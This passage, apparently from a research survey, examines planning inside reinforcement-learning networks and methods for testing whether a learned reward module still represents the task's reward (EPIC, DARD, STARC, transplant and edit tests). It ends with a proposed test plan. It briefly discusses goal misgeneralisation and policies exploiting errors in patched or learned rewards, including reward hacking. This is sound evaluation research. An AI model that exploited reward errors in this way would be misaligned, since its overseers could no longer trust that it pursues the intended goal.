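Retraining is easier here than in most agents because the designers can freeze the world model, edit the reward head and train the actor on imagined trajectories, without collecting new experience in the environment. Results from Plan2Explore, which received its reward functions only after exploring, suggest that this can work when the recorded experience covers the relevant states.

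The critic can slow the process. A reward beyond the end of Dreamer's short imagined paths affects the actor only through the critic's values, which still reflect the old reward. The actor may keep heading for the old goal until the critic has learned values for the new reward.

### Planning in networks without a planner

A part of the agent that bypasses the reward module may be more complex than a simple habit. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks with no built-in planner, transition model or reward module, and found that these networks behaved much like planners.

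The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is a stack of convolutional layers with memory. It runs the stack several times before each action, then outputs action probabilities and an estimated value. In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A DRC with three layers and three repetitions solved 99% of unseen levels, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with up to seven boxes. On harder levels, making the agent wait for up to ten steps before its first move raised success by about 5%, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan.

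*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reproduced this benefit in a newly trained DRC. The benefit emerged within 70 million training steps and kept increasing on hard levels, but later shrank on medium ones. Behaviour alone can't show whether the network plans, because a network with good rules of thumb might also benefit from extra computation.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on a DRC. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that the network stored for that square, and predicted far better than probes that read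 the board itself. The predicted directions formed routes that grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the predictions became more accurate when the agent had to wait.

They then edited these plans in levels they built with a short and a long route. They added the probe's "never" direction to the network's activity on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. In the last layer, these edits made the agent walk the long way and solve the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. For pushing a box the long way, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Results for random edits to the agent's route varied widely, but the gap is large in both tests.

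*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler description of another DRC. Of its 96 channels (maps with one number per square), 59 are path channels, which store planned movements, mostly with a separate channel for each direction. Erasing what the path channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%. Changing the movement channels made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 88.1% of cases.

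The network's weights show how it builds a plan. Filters extend each route a few squares at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase it. If there are two routes for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The numbers in these channels act somewhat like values, but they don't match the training reward. That reward subtracted 0.1 per step, yet activity is no weaker along a longer route. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this timing to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. An engineer who wanted to change the agent's preference for short routes would find no step penalty to edit.

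### Plans outside the labelled planner

If ordinary layers can learn to plan, they could also do so in a hybrid network that also has a labelled planner. The reward module would then govern one plan while the rest of the network followed another, based on whatever preferences it had learned in training.

The MuZero agent that Hamrick and colleagues trained on Sokoban may well have parts that plan without consulting the reward module. Its transition model is a DRC with three layers and one repetition per imagined step, and Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in DRC agents without extra repetitions. A latent state that should represent the next position could therefore also contain a plan. The encoder could contain one too. The agent solves 85% of levels without search, using only the encoder and the policy head, and the encoder is a residual network, a type in which Bush and colleagues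 also found evidence of planning in Sokoban.

None of these studies observed planning in a hybrid agent outside its labelled planner. Hamrick and colleagues measured scores, and the two studies of internal plans examined agents with no labelled planner. The 85% could come from good rules of thumb rather than planning. The same probes would work on a hybrid's encoder and transition model, and an experimenter could then edit the reward head and check whether the decoded routes change.

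### When the actor and the critic disagree

Many agents have a critic that estimates values as well as an actor that picks actions, and it is tempting to read the agent's goals from the critic. In a DRC, both are outputs of the same network, but the actor doesn't consult the critic when it acts. During training, the actor's update is proportional to

$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the return that followed the action and $v_t$ is the critic's estimate. The critic serves mainly as a baseline that makes the updates less noisy, and nothing requires the actor to prefer the states that the critic rates highly.

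Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that ignores the policy prior. In Sokoban, this search with five simulations tries each of the five moves once and takes the one with the highest estimated return. It played much worse than the prior alone, even when it used the real game as its model and only the value estimates were learned. They attribute this to large value errors for moves to which the prior assigns low probability.

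This mismatch concerns accuracy, which is a weaker finding than an actor and a critic having different goals. Different goals are possible in principle. If the exit of every training maze is next to a lamp, the actor could learn to approach lamps while the critic learns to value exits, and both would fit all the training data. Langosco and colleagues (2022) and other researchers on goal misgeneralisation study the broader question of whether an agent's learned goal can differ from its training signal. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic in the Sokoban network probably counts the squares on the planned routes. If so, the critic accounts for a route's length, although the mechanism that chooses between routes does not.

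### Designs that send every action through the planner

Designers can close some of these routes by giving the final layer only the planner's output. The grid version of the VIN does this, and so does ATreeC, the policy-learning variant of TreeQN. Guez and colleagues trained both types of network by reinforcement learning and compared them with networks that have no planner. For Sokoban, they gave the VIN an extra encoder before the planner and an attention module after it. The table shows the share of levels solved.

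| Network | 32 × 32 grid, 1 million steps | 32 × 32 grid, 10 million steps | Sokoban, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 80% | 97% | 56% |
| ATreeC | – | – | 57% |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 90% | 92% |
| Residual network | – | – | 96% |
| DRC | 30% | 99% | 99% |

On the grid, the built-in planner made early learning much faster and barely lowered final performance. In Sokoban, even a plain convolutional network did far better than both planner-based ones. The VIN's planner keeps one value per cell, which suits an agent that only has to find its way, but a Sokoban position also depends on the boxes. On an 8 × 8 board without inner walls, four boxes and the agent can stand in about 38 million different arrangements, which 64 values can't represent separately. So the planner-based networks may have done poorly more because the planner doesn't suit the task than because every action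 has to go through it. A fairer test would take one planner that suits its task and train it with and without a direct connection from the observation to the final layer.

The layers before the planner remain unconstrained even when the routes after it are closed. An encoder can compute the right move itself and then give the planner inputs that produce that move, much as a network in front of a differentiable MPC stage can choose that stage's target. This is harder when the reward module is small and takes input only from nearby cells, which is another reason the original VIN is easier to trust than its larger successors.

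Designers also cannot simply remove the policy prior from a trained agent. When Hamrick and colleagues did this at evaluation, performance collapsed across their tasks, so an agent meant to act through its planner alone probably has to train that way from the start.

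## Tests of whether a reward module still represents reward

A jointly trained agent can perform well even if its reward module no longer represents the task's reward, so the module needs separate tests. The available tests, from weakest to strongest, are inspecting the module's output, measuring its distance from the true reward, using the module in a different planner, and editing the module.

### Looking at the reward

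The simplest tests are to plot the module's output or to correlate it with the true reward over a sample of states. A small example shows how both can mislead. At each step, an agent chooses whether to be in the left or the right room next. The reward is 1 for walking from left to right and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the best plan is to walk back and forth. The table compares this reward with a version shaped by a potential of 0 on the left and −2 on the right, and with a different reward that gives 1 for every step ending in the right room.

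| Move | Task's reward | Shaped version | Reward for being on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left to right | 1 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Right to left | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right to right | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The shaped version penalises the only move that the task rewards. Its correlation with the task's reward is −0.65, but it leads to exactly the same behaviour. The reward for being on the right has a higher correlation, 0.58, but an agent that plans with it walks to the right room and stays there.

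A plausible picture is weak evidence for other reasons too. The sign of a value iteration network's map is arbitrary, a small reward module produces tidy maps whether or not the planner uses them as reward, and the researcher chooses which map to print. The audit of illegal moves in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* avoided this selection problem by covering every state, but it measured the planner's scores, so it couldn't show whether the rewards or the transitions were at fault.

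Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, make rewards easier to read by removing shaping before plotting them. Their method trains a potential $\Phi$ to minimise a cost $J$ that stands for how hard the reward is to read:

$$\min_\Phi \; J\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big)$$

One version of the cost is the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are mostly zero. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. Each has a logarithmic variant. The method needs only the module's outputs, so it works with any kind of network.

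Jenner and Gleave tested preprocessing on 10 × 10 grids with a reward of 1 at a single goal. They shaped this reward with several potentials, including a random one, and preprocessing recovered something close to the original each time. It helped less with rewards learned from demonstrations or from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, which still looked noisy afterwards. Shaping alone could not explain the noise, so they concluded that it probably reflected real errors in the learned rewards.

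The simplified reward may not be unique. In the two-room example, the absolute values in the shaped reward add up to 3. The task's reward reduces the total to 1, but so does a reward of −0.53 for staying on the left, −0.47 for staying on the right and 0 for walking. The logarithmic cost function has a lower value for the task's reward than for this alternative. This is a reason to plot the results of several cost functions, as Jenner and Gleave recommend.

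Designers can also choose a more readable module from the start. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) learns rewards as decision trees from people's preferences between trajectories rather than from a planner's loss. According to the project's summary, reading the trees exposed misaligned rewards without training an agent on them.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

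Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that ignores shaping and positive scaling. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from chosen distributions. If a potential raises the reward for leaving a state, it raises the average reward from that state by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution:

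$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

In the two-room example, choosing an action means choosing the next room, and all four moves can be weighted equally. The shaped reward averages −0.4 from the left room, 1.1 from the right room and 0.35 overall. The standard form for walking from left to right is therefore −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.275. The other entries are calculated the same way.

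| Move | Task's reward and shaped version | Reward for being on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left to left | −0.275 | −0.5 |
| Left to right | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| Right to left | 0.225 | −0.5 |
| Right to right | −0.225 | 0.5 |

The task's reward and its shaped version have the same standard form, so the distance between them is 0. The standard forms of the task's reward and the reward for being on the right have a correlation of about 0.10, so the distance between those two rewards is 0.67. EPIC thus reverses the ranking from the raw correlations.

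Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimising one reward instead of the other, even under different transitions. The limit is very loose. For an 8 × 8 grid with eight moves, uniform coverage and $\gamma = 0.9$, it can be about five million times the product of the distance and the size of the reward. In practice, the distance is more useful for ranking rewards than for guaranteeing performance.

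EPIC draws states independently, so it evaluates a learned reward module on impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room, where training has not constrained the output. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduced a distance, DARD, that takes next states from a transition model instead. In a simulated robot-arm task, the EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.165 for a reward learned from preferences and 0.182 for one learned from reward labels, although agents trained on them earned 32.8 and 82.3 respectively. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050.

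DARD works poorly when nearby transitions all have similar rewards, and errors in the transition model can make different rewards look equivalent. Tests of a jointly trained planner should therefore use the environment's transitions, because the planner's own model may contain the errors that the reward module compensates for.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further and defined a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. One standard form in the family uses the value function $V^\pi$ of any fixed policy, computed with the reward under test:

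$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

Here $S'$ follows the environment's real transitions. The method then scales each standard form to the same size and measures the distance between them. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this distance correlated at 0.856 with the return lost by optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

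STARC is harder to use in large environments, where one has to estimate it from samples. In a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues obtained an estimate of 0.90 for a shaped reward whose actual distance from the true reward was 0, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but the 0.90 alone would not have shown that the shaped reward was equivalent to the true one.

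### What the distances miss

An EPIC distance of zero means that two rewards lead to the same behaviour when a correct planner uses them unchanged. Overwriting a number in a shaped module can still produce the wrong behaviour, as in the A–B–G task. In the two-room example, where the EPIC distance is zero before any edit, suppose that the task stops rewarding the walk from left to right. If an engineer sets that entry to 0 in the shaped module, the entry rises from −0.8, and walking back and forth becomes even more attractive.

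EPIC also ignores scale, so it treats a module that outputs a tenth of every reward as identical to the original. But adding 1 to the scaled module's output has ten times the intended effect.

Shaping can also become harmful when the module is used with another transition model. Many reward heads take the current state and action as input but not the next state, so their output stays the same even if the action has a different result. Suppose a locked door in the new model keeps the agent on the left when it tries to walk right. The original module still outputs a reward of 1 for every attempt, so the agent keeps trying, whereas the shaped module outputs −0.8, so the agent never tries. EPIC and STARC both give a distance of 0 between these modules when computed with the old transitions. For EPIC, adding failed attempts to the coverage distribution would reveal the difference.

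A distance can also give a false alarm. If a value iteration network learns a reward map with its sign flipped and reward filters that flip it back, the map is at distance 1 from one with the correct sign, even though the network behaves correctly. To avoid this, the comparison has to use the numbers that enter the Q-values, after the planner's reward filters have been applied to the map.

### Transplant tests

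A transplant test gives the learned reward to an exact planner with the true dynamics, and measures how much true reward the resulting policy collects. Lazzati and Metelli provide a suitable loss for this kind of use. If $x$ is the policy obtained from the learned reward, $r$ the true reward and $p'$ the dynamics in which the policy will run, the loss is

$$J^*(r;p') - J^x(r;p')$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J^x$ is the return of $x$. Dividing by $J^*$ minus a random policy's return makes results comparable across tasks.

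The test should also cover the other combinations of reward and planner. Pairing the learned reward with the learned transitions measures how well the original agent plans. If the learned reward works well in that pairing but badly with the exact planner, the module has learned an encoding that only its own planner can use. Putting the true reward into the learned planner tests whether that planner treats its input as reward.

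Shah and colleagues in effect ran a transplant test. They trained a value iteration network and its rewards jointly from scratch, then gave the inferred rewards to an optimal planner, which performed poorly with them. Each cell had its own reward parameter, so the test still needs to be repeated on a network with a shared reward module.

The maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues includes a close parallel without a built-in planner: adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. The researchers then trained new policies from scratch on the learned rewards. The table gives the true return (higher is better) and the EPIC distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from random behaviour.

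| Reward used in training | EPIC distance | Policy trained with the reward | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | – | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | – | −5.6 |
| AIRL, reads state only | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, reads state and action | 0.78 | −5.1 | −30.7 |

The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained from scratch on the same AIRL rewards failed badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policies took but wrong on those the new policies tried.

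Large environments have no exact planner, so a poor result on a transplant test may mean only that the approximate planner failed to optimise the reward. A good result can also mislead, because it depends only on the best policy. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

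### Edit tests

An edit test needs a trained agent, a change $\delta(s,a)$ to the reward, and an environment small enough to solve exactly. The experimenter adds $\delta$ to the module's output in the module's own units, adds the same change to the true reward, and solves the edited task. If $G$ is the return in the edited task, a convenient score is

$$\frac{G(\text{agent after edit}) - G(\text{agent before edit})}{G(\text{best policy}) - G(\text{agent before edit})}$$

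A score of 1 means the agent adapted perfectly, 0 means the edit did not help, and a negative score means the edit made things worse.

The edit has to make the old behaviour clearly wrong, or the denominator will be close to zero. Simply counting how often the agent agrees with the best policy is misleading for the same reason. If an edit changes the best move in 10 of 60 cells, an agent that keeps its old behaviour still agrees with the best policy in 83% of all cells.

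Random edits of the same size provide a control. Bush and colleagues used them when they edited plans inside a Sokoban agent. They also varied the strength of their edits and the number of squares they changed, and built levels in which an edit should make the agent solve a puzzle it would otherwise fail. These levels are especially useful because damage to a network can easily make it act worse but is unlikely to make it act better in a specific way.

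An edit test may fail because the agent chooses actions through a route that bypasses the module, or because the module had been compensating for a wrong transition model, and the failure alone doesn't show which. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes a related difficulty with internal world models. In a network trained on the board game Othello, editing the represented board at one layer affected the predictions, but editing several layers worked better, because the network builds and uses its representation of the board across many layers. If information about the goal also reaches the policy directly, editing the reward module alone may also have only a partial effect.

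### Rare states, imagined states and repeated runs

The results of all these tests depend on which states the experimenter includes. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one remote spot in a maze, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.02 on transitions from random behaviour and almost 0 on transitions from an expert, so it looked better than any learned reward. A policy trained on it scored −30.4. Mixing expert and random behaviour, which reached more of the maze, raised the distance to 0.40.

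A test that edits the reward module to set a new goal can send the agent to states that training seldom covered, so it helps to report results for familiar and unfamiliar states separately. If the planner predicts latent states, the experimenter should also compare predicted with real rewards for the same actions, as in Talvitie's shooting game.

Testing one trained network is not enough, because its random starting weights can determine which of several equivalent rewards it learns. If half of all runs ended with a bad module, three runs would still all produce good modules one time in eight. When the true reward is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by their distance from one another and trusting larger groups more. Agreement is more convincing when the rewards come from different training methods, since runs of the same method can agree because they share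 a bias.

### What researchers have tested so far

| Test | Use on jointly trained planners |
|---|---|
| Looking at the reward | Common, including value iteration networks and QMDP-net |
| Error against observed rewards | MuZero, mostly for sums of several rewards |
| EPIC, DARD or STARC | Apparently none |
| Transplant | Shah and colleagues, with a separate reward for each cell |
| Edit | Apparently none on the learned module |

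The gaps could be smaller than they look, because an experiment of this kind might appear only in an appendix. But the more recent work on editing rewards mostly concerns other systems. *HARVE* (2026) edits the final layer of reward models that score language-model answers. If $w$ holds the layer's weights and $P$ projects onto directions associated with reward hacking, the edit is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

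where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The evaluation checks whether the edited model prefers better answers. No planner uses the reward, so it isn't an edit test in the sense needed here.

*Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer, because a reinforcement learning policy optimises the locally patched reward. The paper points out that such a policy searches for high rewards and can exploit errors in the patched function. It also notes that an edit may introduce a requirement absent from the training data, in which case comparing the patched reward with the original can't show whether the edit worked.

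World models complicate these tests further. *CausalDreamer* (2026) separates the reward-relevant parts of its latent state from the rest, but its reward head takes input from agent tokens and is not restricted to those parts. Changing only the reward-relevant parts might therefore leave some of the predicted reward unchanged. In Dreamer 4, an edit test would have to include the imagination training that Hafner and colleagues describe, because the finished policy never uses the reward head.

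### A test plan for a small value iteration network

The first complete set of tests could use the design by Tamar and colleagues on 8 × 8 grids. Reaching the goal would give a reward of 1 and end the episode, entering a patch of mud would give −0.3, every other step would give −0.01, and walls would block movement. Including both mud and walls makes it possible to distinguish a real penalty from a substitute for a missing transition. The network would receive the walls, mud and goal as input, train only on an exact planner's moves, and choose actions from its Q-values alone.

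The thresholds below are judgement calls, and the experimenters should fix them before training. They should also run the procedure on two planners whose results are known in advance. An exact planner with the true reward must pass, and the stay-put planner from the A–B–G example must fail the edit tests.

1. *Check performance.* Run the network on 500 new grids. It fails if it reaches the goal on fewer than 95% of them, and later results would then say little about competent agents.
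2. *Recover the units.* Match the planner's channels to the eight moves and apply the reward filters to the map, which gives a learned reward $\hat r(s,a)$. Over all moves that walls don't block, find the scale $c$ and potential $\Phi$ that bring $c\,\hat r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ closest to the task's reward. Failure means that a move has no matching channel, that $c$ is not positive, or that more than 10% of the variance in the task's reward remains unexplained. A large $\Phi$ isn't a failure, but it warns the experimenters to add to rewards rather than overwrite them.
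3. *Look at the reward.* Preprocess $\hat r$ with several costs and show the results to someone who hasn't seen the grids. The module fails if that person can't find the goal and the mud.
4. *Measure the distance.* Compute STARC exactly, using the true transitions. Failure means that $\hat r$ is closer to a decoy, such as the optimal value of the next cell or a reward that ignores mud, than to the task's reward.
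5. *Transplant the reward.* Give $\hat r$ to exact value iteration with the true transitions. The module fails if the resulting policy covers less than 95% of the gap in return between a random policy and the best one.
6. *Edit the reward.* In separate trials, move the goal's reward, remove the mud's penalty, and add a second, larger goal. Convert each change to the module's units with $c$. A score below 0.9 for any type of edit is a failure, as is a score no better than that of random edits. Then raise the reward of a wall cell to that of open floor. This should change nothing, because the wall still blocks movement, so the network fails if it starts trying to walk through.
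7. *Move to unfamiliar places.* Repeat the edits on cells that the expert's paths rarely cross and on layouts that the training set left out, such as goals at the end of long corridors. A drop of more than 0.1 in the edit score counts as failure.
8. *Repeat the training.* Train 20 networks from different starting weights and count those that pass, rather than averaging their scores. The method fails if any network performs well in the first step but fails a transplant or an edit. Even 20 passes would leave some doubt, because a method that fails in 14% of runs would produce them about one time in 20.

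An ordinary value iteration network will probably pass the test when the goal moves and fail it when a wall cell changes. DT-VIN could pass both tests if it has learned to represent walls as blocked moves.
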